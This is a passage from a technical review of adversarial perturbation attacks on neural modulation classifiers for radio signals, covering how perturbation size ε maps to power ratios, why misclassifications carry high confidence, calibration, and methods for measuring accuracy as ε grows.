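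| Scaling of the window | Mean power P | PSR at ε = 0.001 | PSR at ε = 0.05 | ε for a PSR of −10 dB | ε for a PSR of −20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean power is 1 | 1 | −57.0 dB | −23.0 dB | 0.224 | 0.071 |
| Energy per symbol is 1 (8 samples per symbol) | 1/8 | −48.0 dB | −14.0 dB | 0.079 | 0.025 |
| Energy of the whole window is 1 | 1/128 | −35.9 dB | −1.9 dB | 0.020 | 0.0063 |
| Magnitudes in the window sum to 1 | 1/16,384 | −14.8 dB | +19.1 dB | 0.0017 | 0.00055 |

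For the same ε, the perturbation's power relative to the signal rises by 42 dB, a factor of more than 16,000, from the first row to the last. Ahmed and colleagues used ε = 0.05, which is a mild perturbation if the signal has unit power. If the window has unit energy instead, the perturbation has 64% of the signal's power. In the last row it has 82 times the signal's power, so the perturbed waveform no longer resembles the original.

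### When ε is a different quantity

Some papers instead use ε for a limit on the whole perturbation. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (2019), which proposes perturbing a transmission to hide its modulation, ε bounds the L2 norm over all samples together. The attack takes sign steps and then projects the result onto an L2 ball of radius ε. *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries* (2020) also limits the L2 norm, and uses the name FGSM for an attack that uses its total power budget in one step.

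For a perturbation of L2 norm r over N complex samples, PSR = r²/(N·P). In a window of unit energy, N·P is 1, so the PSR is r². An L2 limit of 0.1 therefore gives a PSR of −20 dB. If the window has 128 complex samples, a per-value limit of 0.1 gives +4 dB. The two readings of "ε = 0.1" then differ by 24 dB, and the gap widens with longer windows.

*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) reports accuracy against "ε (or PNR)", using PGD on 1,000 windows at an SNR of 10 dB. At a fixed SNR and input scale, each ε corresponds to one maximum PNR. That correspondence holds only for that setup, so ε and PNR aren't interchangeable for a reader using a different SNR or input scale.

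Other papers start from the power ratio. *Conformal Shield* (2024), which presents a detector of perturbed signals, measures perturbations by their PSR. *SafeAMC* (2021), a study of training on perturbed examples, sets its per-value limit on RML2016.10a from a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 20 dB and expresses its PGD steps as fractions of that limit. Other researchers can reproduce those settings at any input scale. The sign convention still causes confusion, because a higher signal-to-perturbation ratio means a weaker attack. *SafeAMC* calls 15 dB a high value when discussing overfitting, although it is the lower of the paper's two training ratios and so the stronger perturbation.

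### The scale of RML2016.10a

O'Shea and West say each stored window has a fixed energy of 1, so P is 1/128, or 0.0078, and a typical I or Q value is about 0.06. By this description, the third row of the table applies, and a perturbation with ε = 0.001 is nearly 36 dB below the signal.

The dataset would belong in the last row instead if the generating code were slightly different. Scaling to unit energy means dividing by the square root of the sum of squared magnitudes. If the code divided by the plain sum of magnitudes, a constant-magnitude signal would have samples of magnitude 1/128, and ε = 0.001 would be about −15 dB. Signals whose magnitude fluctuates would have somewhat more power after the same division, so the figure for a noise-like window would be about −16 dB.

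Sathyanarayanan lists six errors in RML2016.10a and its generating code: clock errors too small to matter, a static channel instead of a fading one, the wrong noise level, impairments applied in the wrong order, near-silent audio for analog signals and an unrealistic setting for GFSK. None of them concerns normalisation. This is only weak evidence that the scaling matches O'Shea and West's description, because the list concentrates on how realistic the signals are. DeepSig, which distributes the dataset, calls it a "more normalized version" of its predecessor but doesn't say how it was normalised.

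A tester can check the scaling directly in the stored file by summing the squared magnitudes in any window and, separately, the magnitudes. For a constant-magnitude signal, scaling to unit energy makes these sums 1 and about 11, respectively, while dividing by the sum of magnitudes makes them about 0.008 and 1. Without this check, converting a published ε on RML2016.10a to decibels carries an uncertainty of about 20 dB, unless the paper states its scaling.

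The noise error on Sathyanarayanan's list affects every PNR that relies on the dataset's SNR labels. For a signal of unit power and an intended SNR of S dB, the noise should have a standard deviation of 10^(−S/20), but the code uses 10^(−S/10). At a label of 10 dB, the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.316, and the true SNR is 20 dB. The true SNR in decibels is twice the label, so the intended range of −20 to 20 dB becomes −40 to 40 dB.

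If the labeled SNR is 10 dB, a perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB would have a PNR of 0 dB, making it as strong as the noise. But if the true SNR is 20 dB, the perturbation has ten times the noise's power. The error vanishes at a label of 0 dB and reverses for negative labels, where the noise is stronger than the label implies. Researchers can avoid the error by generating clean signals themselves and adding noise of known power.

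### What "near-identical" means

Researchers usually require an adversarial example to look the same as the original input. A person can judge this for an image, but people don't normally look at or listen to a radio signal in the form a classifier receives, so researchers have used several other tests.

In *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2020) judged by eye whether perturbations were noticeable. They took signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, used the I and Q samples to rebuild a waveform on a carrier, and plotted the clean and perturbed versions over each other in different colours. At ε = 0.001, they found the two lines visually indistinguishable for both a white-box and a black-box attack. At 0.002, shown for the black-box attack, they saw slight differences in amplitude and small peaks like those from noise. They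 concluded that 0.001 was the better setting but still considered 0.002 usable.

The settings 0.001 and 0.002 differ by 6 dB, but neither can be converted to a power relative to the signal, because Lin and colleagues give no input scale or power ratio. If each signal had unit energy, a change of 0.002 would be about 3% of a typical I or Q value and hard to see in a plot. If the sample magnitudes summed to 1, it would be about 36% and should produce visible peaks. Their description of the plots fits the second scale better. So does the loss of accuracy they report at 0.001, since at unit energy that perturbation would be 36 dB below the signal, surprisingly weak for such an effect. Other preprocessing could also explain both observations.

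An overlay is a crude test even when its scale is known, because the result depends on the size of the plot, the thickness of the lines and which windows the researchers choose to show. Putting I and Q back on a carrier also merges them into one oscillating line, which can hide the box-shaped steps that Flowers and colleagues could see in the Q channel of a BPSK signal. In one respect the overlay is too strict, because an eavesdropper has only the perturbed signal and no clean copy to compare it with.

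*Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022) replaces visual inspection with two measurements. One, the fitting difference, divides the summed squared changes by the signal's summed squared deviations from its mean. For a signal that averages zero, this equals the PSR as a plain ratio. For an AM signal with a strong, steady carrier, subtracting the mean can remove most of the denominator, making the fitting difference much larger than the PSR. The paper uses it instead of the largest change in any one sample because that maximum doesn't reflect the quality of the whole waveform. This objection applies to PGD but not to the one-step sign perturbation, whose total power follows directly from ε.

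The other measurement is the share of the perturbation's energy that lies outside the signal's frequency band. Two perturbations with the same PSR can have very different shares, and energy in an otherwise empty part of the spectrum is easier to notice.

Sadeghi and Larsson compare the perturbation with the noise and call the perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" when the PNR is at or below 0 dB, since the receiver already has to cope with random disturbances of that size. Other laboratories can reproduce this measure, and it doesn't depend on visual judgment.

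If the perturbation may be no stronger than the noise (a PNR of at most 0 dB), the largest allowed PSR depends on the SNR. At an SNR of 18 dB, the PSR can be up to −18 dB. At 0 dB, the perturbation can have as much power as the signal, and at −10 dB it can have ten times as much. At the limit, the perturbation and noise together have twice the noise's power, a 3 dB rise that a receiver could measure if its noise level were well known. At a PNR of −10 dB, the rise is only 0.4 dB. The comparison also considers only power, so it ignores the constant magnitude that distinguishes a gradient-sign perturbation from random noise.

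Flowers and colleagues instead measure the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly, whatever the waveform looks like.

How much a signal can change before bits are lost depends heavily on its modulation. With unit power, rectangular pulses, no noise and a perfectly synchronised receiver, a BPSK bit flips only if the perturbation moves I by at least 1. A shift of 0.316 in I or Q takes a 16-QAM symbol halfway to its neighbour, and a shift of 0.154 does the same in 64-QAM. As power ratios, these values of ε are +3, −7 and −13 dB. A perturbation at −10 dB would therefore leave every BPSK and 16-QAM bit intact but could corrupt some 64-QAM bits. Noise and real filters shift these thresholds.

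The bit error rate can therefore stay the same even when the waveform changes in a large and obvious way. This is especially true of BPSK, where the receiver ignores the Q channel but an observer who looks at it could spot the perturbation at once. The bit error rate test also has no direct equivalent for the three analog modulations in RML2016.10a, which carry no bits. The test is uninformative when the attacker has direct access to the eavesdropper's classifier, because the attack then leaves the intended receiver's bits unaffected at any ε.

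*On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) calls a perturbation "imperceptible" if it is too small to change the true label. This matters most for closely related modulations. A strong enough perturbation might spread the 16 points of a 16-QAM signal until the window fits 64-QAM equally well, and classifying it as 64-QAM would then hardly be an error. *SafeAMC* raises a similar possibility for its own results, where the perturbation may have been strong enough to turn one high-order modulation into another. The transmitter's actual modulation can't show whether the true label has changed, because it stays the same however badly the samples are distorted. A better test would be whether the best possible classifier for the known signal and noise model still favours the original modulation after the perturbation.

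### Making a reported ε interpretable

To let readers convert ε to signal power, a paper must report the mean power of the windows at the point where the attack adds the perturbation. It also needs to state whether ε limits each I and Q value, the magnitude of each complex sample, or the L2 norm of the whole window, and to give the window length for an L2 limit. If the classifier rescales its input afterwards, the paper should report that too, because otherwise a reader may apply ε at the wrong scale.

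The PSR should be calculated from the perturbation the attack actually produced, particularly for PGD. If the windows differ in power, a fixed ε gives them different PSRs, and the range is more informative than the average. Calculating a PNR requires a measured or specified SNR and knowing whether it is defined per sample or per symbol. The SNR label in RML2016.10a is not enough on its own.

A complete statement of perturbation size can be short, such as "ε = 0.02 on every I and Q value, added after scaling each window of 128 complex samples to unit energy, at a measured SNR of 10 dB per sample." The window's mean power is then 0.0078, of which the signal makes up ten elevenths, and the perturbation has a PSR of −9.5 dB and a PNR of 0.5 dB.

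## Why the wrong label can come with high confidence

The size of a perturbation doesn't determine the classifier's confidence in its new label. In November 2018, Ahmed and colleagues at the avionics company Rockwell Collins published two signals that a modulation classifier labelled with about 80% and 90% confidence after a gradient-sign perturbation. They found this disconcerting because the perturbed waveforms looked almost the same as the originals.

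### The two signals

Ahmed and colleagues generated their data with the public script for RML2016.10a and excluded windows below −4 dB from training. Their network used the same layer types as VT-CNN2. They trained 80 versions with different layer sizes, learning rates and regularisation, and picked one for its accuracy and modest size. Without an attack, the chosen network labelled 78% of the test windows correctly, and most of its errors were between modulations in the usual two pairs. They then applied the one-step perturbation with ε = 0.05.

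Both plotted signals have a high SNR. One went from the right label to a wrong one, which Ahmed and colleagues describe as the more typical case, and the other went from a wrong label to the right one. Only the first is therefore a confident error, and Ahmed and colleagues report no confidence figures for any other window. This example shows that confident errors occur, but not how often.

The paper doesn't state the input scale, only that the inputs were raw samples "with and without scaling". The near-identical waveforms suggest that the samples were close to unit power, where ε = 0.05 is a mild perturbation. If each window had been scaled to unit energy, the same perturbation would be obvious in a plot.

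The corrected signal is odd because the perturbation lowered the loss for the true label, which it is meant to raise. Before the perturbation, the network misclassified the signal, so the true class had a probability of at most 50% and a loss of at least 0.69. Afterwards, the true class had a probability of about 80% or more and a loss of about 0.22 or less.

This can't happen if the logits are linear functions of the input and the gradient is correct. The cross-entropy loss is then convex, so it never falls below its tangent, and a step that raises the tangent raises the loss by at least as much. As mentioned earlier, Ahmed and colleagues may have used the predicted label, or the loss may curve strongly within ε. The gradient could also have pointed the wrong way if it was computed with the network's 60% dropout still active.

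### From logit gaps to percentages

Under softmax, the ratio between two classes' probabilities is exp(d), where d is the difference between their logits. If two classes share nearly all the probability, the leader's confidence is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of 1.39 gives the top class odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence, and a gap of 2.20 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. With more competing classes, the top class needs a larger gap to reach the same confidence. The table compares one strong competing class with ten equally strong ones, the most that an 11-class network can have.

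| Confidence in the top class | Gap with one rival | Gap with ten equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.30 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.69 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.90 |

Whether a gap of 2.20 is large depends on the network, since logits have no fixed unit. Doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer doubles every gap, which raises a probability of 90% to 98.8% without changing any labels. Softmax also has no output for "none of these", because the 11 probabilities add up to one for any input, including a waveform unlike anything in the training data.

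### Moving the gap with 256 small changes

Suppose a network labels a window of 256 I and Q values correctly with 90% confidence, and only one other label is plausible, so the gap between the two labels' logits is 2.20. If the gap's gradient has a mean absolute value of 0.34, changing a typical value by 0.01 moves the gap by only 0.0034.

If the logits are roughly linear over this distance, the sign perturbation moves the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. At ε = 0.05, that is 0.05 × 256 × 0.34, or about 4.35. The gap goes from +2.20 to about −2.15, and the network assigns 90% probability to the wrong class.

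| ε | Logit gap | Right class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.20 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01 | +1.33 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.02 | +0.46 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.03 | −0.41 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.04 | −1.28 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.05 | −2.15 | 10% | 90% |

If the same-sized changes to the input have random signs, their effects on the gap mostly cancel. The total effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.34 × √256, or 0.27, if the gradient entries have equal magnitudes. A shift of one standard deviation in either direction leaves the right class with a probability between 87% and 92%. Reaching the decision boundary, where the two classes tie, would take a shift of about eight standard deviations.

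High initial confidence doesn't weaken the perturbation. With two classes, the loss gradient is the gap's gradient multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the true class's probability. The magnitude of that factor is 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 99%, but the sign function discards magnitude, so every value in both windows still changes by the full ±ε. The more confident window starts with a larger gap, so reducing the gap by 4.35 from 99% confidence would leave the right class just ahead, at 56%.

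With more than two classes, a high loss does not require a confident error, because the loss depends only on the true class's probability. If that probability is 1%, one wrong class could have 99%, or ten could have 9.9% each. But the gradient tends to concentrate probability on one wrong class, because it weights each wrong class by its current probability. In the earlier 16-QAM window, nearly all of the upward push went to 64-QAM, the class already in second place.

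*Conformal Shield* starts from a different hypothesis, that an attack raises the probabilities of several alternative classes and no wrong class necessarily dominates. Its test builds a set of plausible labels for each window at an SNR of 16 dB. The sets grew markedly with perturbation power under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the effect was hard to see under the one-step sign attack. These results give the hypothesis some support for the stronger attacks but little for the kind that Ahmed and colleagues used. Even that support is indirect, because the sets pool the outputs of ten networks and could also grow because the networks disagree.

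### Stopping at the boundary or passing it

In the example, the label changes at ε ≈ 0.025, and increasing ε further adds confidence to the wrong class. A fixed-size attack uses the same ε regardless of where the decision boundary lies. A window that would have flipped at 0.005 gets the same perturbation size as one that needed 0.045, so the first ends up far past the boundary.

A minimum-size attack stops as soon as the label changes. Sadeghi and Larsson's bisection search works this way, so it ends with the top two classes nearly tied and neither much above 50%. The same network can therefore make high-confidence errors in one paper and low-confidence errors in another only because the stopping rules differ. In the linear example, reaching 90% confidence in the wrong class takes twice the ε needed just to change the label, or 6 dB more power.

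Adversarial examples are often described as fragile. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), a study of image classifiers, proposes that adversarial images lie close to decision boundaries, so small further changes affect their labels more than they affect those of clean images. That fits a minimum-size attack. After a fixed step, however, the window can be about as far from the boundary as it was before. In the example, the gap is 2.20 before the step and 2.15 in the other direction after it.

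Flowers and colleagues tested this fragility by adding random noise to single signal windows perturbed at a PSR of −10 dB. For a BPSK window, noise with roughly half the perturbation's power restored the correct label on average. A QPSK window's logits were also sensitive to noise, but its label stayed wrong. The 8PSK and 16-QAM windows showed no such effect. One window per modulation is too few to establish which behaviour is typical, but the results show that some perturbed signals aren't close to the decision boundary.

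### Logits of a BPSK and a 16-QAM signal

Flowers and colleagues also recorded the logits as a perturbation grew. They took single windows, computed the sign pattern, and scaled it from a PSR of −40 dB to 0 dB in 1 dB steps. They summarised the 11 curves with the logit margin, which they call the "difference in logits". The margin shows both whether the label is correct and how close it is to changing. A confusion matrix wouldn't change until a label flipped, and the softmax probability of the true class doesn't show whether that class still ranks highest.

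The BPSK window's label changed only when the PSR rose above about −15 dB, while the 16-QAM window's label changed at about −30 dB, with roughly a thirtieth of the perturbation power. On this network's unit-power scale, these thresholds correspond to ε ≈ 0.126 and ε ≈ 0.022. The 16-QAM threshold is close to the 0.025 in the worked example, so a mean absolute gradient of around 0.34 is at least a reasonable order of magnitude for a window that starts near 90% confidence.

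The network mislabeled the perturbed BPSK signal as other modulations from the same family, whose symbols are points in the I/Q plane. It did not label the signal as frequency-shift keying or an analog modulation.

As the perturbation on the 16-QAM window grew further, the margin first fell well below zero and then rose back towards it. At the strongest settings, the classifier only narrowly mislabelled the window as 64-QAM. A margin of −m limits the wrong label's confidence to 1/(1 + exp(−m)), so the confidence in 64-QAM was at most slightly above 50%. A perturbation with less power would have produced a more confident error.

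If the logits were linear, such a recovery would be impossible. The margin would be one linear function minus the largest of ten others, so once it began to fall along a straight line, it would never rise again. The 16-QAM curve is therefore direct evidence of curvature in the logits, although Flowers and colleagues' network also rescales each perturbed window to unit power, which changes the path somewhat at the strongest settings. The sign pattern comes from the slope at the clean window, and far enough from that window, some of the signs no longer reduce the margin. The table of ε values above is thus a fair guide only to small perturbations.

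### Clean confidence and the chance of a wrong label

If a larger gap takes a larger perturbation to erase, windows that the network labels confidently should be harder to flip. Lin and colleagues looked for this pattern across the 11 modulations of RML2016.10a. For each modulation, at SNRs of 2, 10 and 18 dB, they averaged the network's softmax confidence on the clean windows it labelled correctly. They then measured the share of those windows that the network mislabelled after a white-box gradient-sign perturbation.

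The attack generally succeeded less often on modulations with higher confidence. It succeeded on no more than 40% of windows for AM-SSB, PAM4 and GFSK, which had high confidence, and on 60% or more for 16-QAM, 64-QAM and WBFM, which had low confidence. The last three belong to pairs that classifiers confuse even without an attack, so one would expect a small gap.

Their account of BPSK contradicts itself. One sentence lists it with AM-DSB and QPSK among the classes with relatively low confidence, and also with AM-SSB and PAM4 among those above 90%. A later sentence counts BPSK among the less secure modulations. The discussion never mentions 8PSK, so "BPSK" is most likely a misprint for "8PSK" in the low-confidence list and in the later sentence. Flowers and colleagues' robust BPSK window is consistent with that reading, but it is only one window.

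The inverse relation between confidence and vulnerability compares class averages, and a class can resist attack for reasons other than confidence. Resistance depends on the gap between the top two class scores, divided by how steeply that gap changes with the input. Two modulations with 95% confidence could differ widely in this steepness, which average confidence doesn't measure.

Lin and colleagues measured confidence only before the attack. The two-class arithmetic implies that, at a fixed ε, the windows classified with the least confidence before the attack should produce the most confident errors after it. With the gradient from the worked example, a window that starts at 60% confidence goes from a gap of 0.41 to −3.95, which gives the wrong class 98%. The starting confidence needn't be that low. In an illustration used by Lin and colleagues, a network correctly labelled an image of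 a sports car with 85% confidence, then labelled it a radio with 99% confidence after a perturbation too small to notice.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

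Neural networks are often poorly calibrated even on ordinary data, meaning that their confidence doesn't match their accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that advances in network design had reduced errors but made calibration worse. It recommends temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T before softmax and chooses T on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. According to *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), deep networks become even more overconfident when test data differ from the training data, and adversarial examples are an extreme case of such a difference.

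Radio classifiers can also be overconfident. *MUSE* (2026), a network that uses millimetre-wave radio for sensing tasks such as recognising gestures, was overconfident on all four of its test datasets, and temperature scaling cut its calibration error by 45–70%. In *Demonstrating confidence in RF machine learning systems*, Judah and Kuzdeba (2024) treat calibration as one condition for using a modulation classifier outside the laboratory.

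*Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (2022) directly tested whether a classifier's softmax probabilities are trustworthy, using 24 modulations at SNRs of 6 dB and above. For each window, it listed the most probable modulations until their probabilities added up to at least 90%. If the probabilities were trustworthy, the list would contain the true modulation at least 90% of the time. Over 32 runs, the average was below 90%, and the results varied widely between runs. The network had only 4,800 training windows, very few for 24 classes, so a better-trained one might do better.

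Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, compared three classifiers on RML2016.10a and a later 24-class dataset: a single CNN, an average of 15 such CNNs, and a Bayesian network, which uses probability distributions in place of fixed weights. The single CNN made the most predictions with over 80% confidence, and the Bayesian network made the fewest. Yang and Sahay take this as a sign that the single CNN is overconfident, but the count alone doesn't show that, because a classifier that is usually right should often have high confidence. Their better evidence is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which was worse for the single CNN than for the average of 15.

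Yang and Sahay also call the Bayesian network overconfident, because its confidence intervals stayed narrow when it was wrong. Those intervals measure how far several sampled versions of the network disagree, rather than how high their confidence is. If every version gives the same wrong class 40%, the interval is narrow even though the confidence is low. Yang and Sahay then perturbed the windows with the gradient-sign method, but they report only accuracy for those windows, so it is unclear how confident the resulting errors were.

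Poor calibration can explain why a wrong label has 90% confidence instead of 75%, but not why the label is wrong. In the worked example, T = 2 would halve the final gap to −1.08 and reduce the wrong class to 75%, but that class would still be the label. The clean window would also drop from 90% to 75%. The two windows have gaps of almost equal size and opposite sign, so a detector that uses only the top probability must treat them almost alike. A T chosen on clean data also isn't guaranteed to calibrate confidence on perturbed data, where accuracy at 90% confidence may be close to zero.

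### What a likelihood classifier would report

For some signals, an exact probability is available as a standard of comparison. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, use the likelihood function for a channel that adds only Gaussian noise. Let r₁ to r_T be the received symbols, σ² the noise variance in each of I and Q, and s₁ to s_M the constellation points of a candidate modulation. Each symbol's likelihood is the average, over the M points, of

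exp(−|r − s|² / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

and the likelihood of the whole window is the product over its symbols. If all modulations are equally common, a modulation's posterior probability is its likelihood divided by the sum of all the likelihoods. (Maroto and colleagues print this with the logarithms of the likelihoods, which wouldn't give the posterior and is presumably a slip.)

This posterior is also a softmax, with the log-likelihoods as logits, so both classifiers use the same formula to produce their percentages. But the noise level fixes the scale of the log-likelihoods, while training sets the scale of a network's logits.

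In this example, BPSK and QPSK have unit-power constellations, with BPSK points at ±1 on the I axis and QPSK points on the diagonals. The SNR is 10 dB per symbol, so the noise variance σ² is 0.05 in each of I and Q. A BPSK symbol received exactly on its point has a log-likelihood 5.86 higher under BPSK than under QPSK, and over 16 symbols the gap is about 94. Shifting every symbol by 0.05 in both I and Q, in the direction that most favors QPSK, reduces the gap to 5.33 per symbol and about 85 in total. The probability of BPSK is still practically 100%. Closing the gap would take a shift of about 0.33 in both I and Q, which is a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −6.7 dB.

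The posterior is also uncertain when the evidence is weak. At the same SNR, neighbouring 64-QAM levels are 0.31 apart on each axis and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the noise largely blurs the grid. With only 16 symbols, the posterior would rarely reach 90% for 16-QAM over 64-QAM. A network that regularly outputs 90% for such windows is more confident than the samples justify.

Ordinary training encourages a wide gap between the correct label's score and the others. As Maroto and colleagues point out, the labels require full confidence on every training window, however noisy. The cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the gap is infinite, so training keeps rewarding wider gaps even on windows that the network already labels correctly. When the gap widens over the same distance between inputs, the scores respond more steeply to each input value, and the attacker exploits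 that steeper response.

To test whether better labels would help, Maroto and colleagues trained networks on the likelihood-based probabilities and attacked them with seven-step PGD at a PSR of −20 dB. On a Gaussian channel, accuracy under attack rose from 19.5% with ordinary labels to 27.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 85.9% to 86.6%. Just removing the training windows whose labels disagreed with the likelihood function gave 24.6% accuracy under attack. With fading channels added, the improvement shrank to about one percentage point, less than the variation between runs. Overconfident labels seem to be part of the cause, but most of the vulnerability remained when they were replaced.

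The likelihood classifier isn't a ready replacement. It needs to know the noise level, the channel and the transmitter's filter, and Maroto and colleagues note that even small errors in these have a major effect on its performance. Its log-likelihoods also steepen in proportion to 1/σ², so at a high SNR it can be extremely confident, even in the wrong modulation if its assumptions are wrong.

### Why the logits respond so strongly

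The worked example takes the gradient of 0.34 as given. A full explanation of confident errors must also cover why trained networks have such gradients, and researchers disagree on that. Gorton and Lewis (2025) state in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is no consensus on the fundamental mechanism. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists candidate explanations from research on images, including the geometry of decision boundaries in high dimensions, local linearity, large weight matrices, steep gradients and reliance on predictive but fragile features.

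Several of these explanations describe the same fact at different levels. Local linearity explains how 256 small effects add up, and it accounts well for the overshoot past the boundary. It doesn't explain why the individual effects are as large as they are, and the recovery of the 16-QAM margin shows where it fails. The "steep gradients" explanation restates the 0.34 figure.

The fragile-features account offers an explanation for the high confidence. Training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that a tiny change can erase or imitate. If a faint pattern usually accompanies 64-QAM in the training data, the network can learn to treat it as good evidence for that label. A perturbation that adds the pattern should then produce a confident 64-QAM prediction. Consistent with this, Maroto and colleagues describe how modulation classifiers trained to resist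 perturbations base their decisions on more sensible features, such as the I and Q components of the symbols. This suggests that ordinary networks rely partly on other features, though it doesn't identify them.

A newer explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small linear networks in which they could control this overlap. They derived the perturbation that most increases the logit difference between two classes, and it was nearly parallel to the one PGD found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with zero for random directions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause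 adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. Training for robustness also had this effect in ResNet18, a standard image network.

Both studies used toy tasks and images, and the simplest version of the superposition argument fits a modulation classifier poorly. An image network may have to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, whereas VT-CNN2 distinguishes 11 classes using 256, which is ample for every class to have its own direction. Class directions could still overlap, because Stevinson and colleagues note that similar classes can share part of their representation and that regularised training can make a network use fewer dimensions than it has. In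 a modulation classifier, 16-QAM and 64-QAM are the obvious pair to check. If their directions in the last layer overlap much more than those of, say, BPSK and GFSK, superposition could help explain why a 16-QAM window is misclassified at a thirtieth of the power that a BPSK window withstands. Measuring that overlap requires only the weights of the last layer, without running an attack.

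## Measuring how accuracy falls as epsilon grows

Because individual windows fail at such different perturbation powers, testing one example or one value of ε gives little information about a classifier. Testers therefore perturb every window in a test set at several values of ε and plot the share that the network still labels correctly at each value.

### Running the test

The test windows must not appear in the training data. Flowers and colleagues set aside a random 30% of RML2016.10a, balanced across modulations and SNR levels, which gives 300 test windows for each combination of modulation and SNR. An accuracy of 50% measured on 300 windows has a sampling error of about 6 points either way, so small bumps in the curve for a single modulation may be due to chance.

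The *rfml* example, in which accuracy drops from 83.1% to 9.2%, breaks this rule, as its documentation warns. The script loads a trained network and then draws a fresh split that puts 90% of the windows in the test set, so the network was probably trained on many of them. The overlap seems to have inflated the clean accuracy very little, since the training script reports 83.0% on its own held-out windows at the same SNR of 18 dB. But that network was trained for only three passes over the data, and one trained for hundreds could memorise far more.

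Results need to be separated by SNR, because an average over all levels mixes windows the network can classify with windows it can't. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Communication*, Hwang, Choi and Hwang (2026) attacked a modified VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a with one gradient-sign step. Average accuracy fell from 54.0% to 17.6%. At SNRs of 0 dB and above, it fell from about 79% to 31%. Those levels make up half the dataset, so accuracy on the noisier half must have fallen from about 29% to 4%.

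Measuring accuracy separately for each modulation matters because overall accuracy can fall steeply while several modulations are almost unaffected. Some AM-DSB and WBFM windows are indistinguishable before any attack, and 16-QAM windows are misclassified at small epsilon.

The sweep starts at ε = 0, where accuracy must match the clean accuracy exactly. If it doesn't, the attack code is scaling or clipping the input. After that, equal steps in decibels work well, such as every 2 or 3 dB from a PSR of −50 dB to 0 dB. The one-step attack needs one gradient per window for the whole sweep, because ε only scales a fixed sign pattern, but PGD has to run again at every ε.

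Any strong enough disturbance lowers accuracy, so the test also needs a control with the same power as the perturbation but not its direction. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε on every I and Q value has the same average power, 2ε² per complex sample. A second control adds either +ε or −ε to each value at random. This changes each value by the same magnitude as the gradient-sign perturbation, so any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the choice of signs.

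The last step is to run a stronger attack, normally PGD, on the same windows at the same ε. For one of the networks discussed below, skipping this step would have meant reporting an accuracy of 45% instead of 17%.

### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test windows that the network labels correctly under attack. The definition of "attack success rate" varies between papers. Lin and colleagues divide by the number of windows that the network labelled correctly before the attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* divides by the number of all test signals, so the success rate of an untargeted attack equals 100% minus the adversarial accuracy.

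Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 windows correctly. After a perturbation, it mislabels 520 of those 800 but correctly labels 20 of the other 200. The network now labels 300 windows correctly, an adversarial accuracy of 30%. The success rate is 65% by Lin and colleagues' definition (520 of 800) and 70% by the other definition (700 of 1,000).

The gap between the two definitions widens as clean accuracy drops. At an SNR of −20 dB, where an 11-class network is guessing, the all-signals definition gives a success rate of about 91% even at ε = 0. The definition that counts only initially correct windows correctly gives 0% at ε = 0, although at −20 dB the network got most of those windows right by chance.

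A reader can often convert between these measures. If c is the clean accuracy and a the adversarial accuracy, the success rate among initially correct windows is at least 1 − a/c. It is higher if the perturbation also corrected some windows, because those raise a. For Hwang and colleagues' averages, this gives at least 67%. The all-signals rate would be 82%, but 46 points of that are errors the network made without the perturbation.

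### One-step curves and the noise control

Flowers and colleagues ran the sweep on RML2016.10a, with Gaussian noise as a control. Their network was VT-CNN2 with filters seven samples long instead of three. At a PSR of −30 dB, the sign perturbation already lowered accuracy more than the noise did. At −10 dB, it brought overall accuracy below the 9% expected from random guessing. Gaussian noise needed a PSR of −2 dB to have the same effect, which is 8 dB more, or about six times the power.

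The accuracy reported under noise is hard to reconcile with the clean results. Noise at a PSR of −2 dB gives a nearly noiseless window an SNR of about 2 dB. The similar network in the *rfml* example labels 81.3% of windows at that SNR correctly, so accuracy under this noise should be well above chance.

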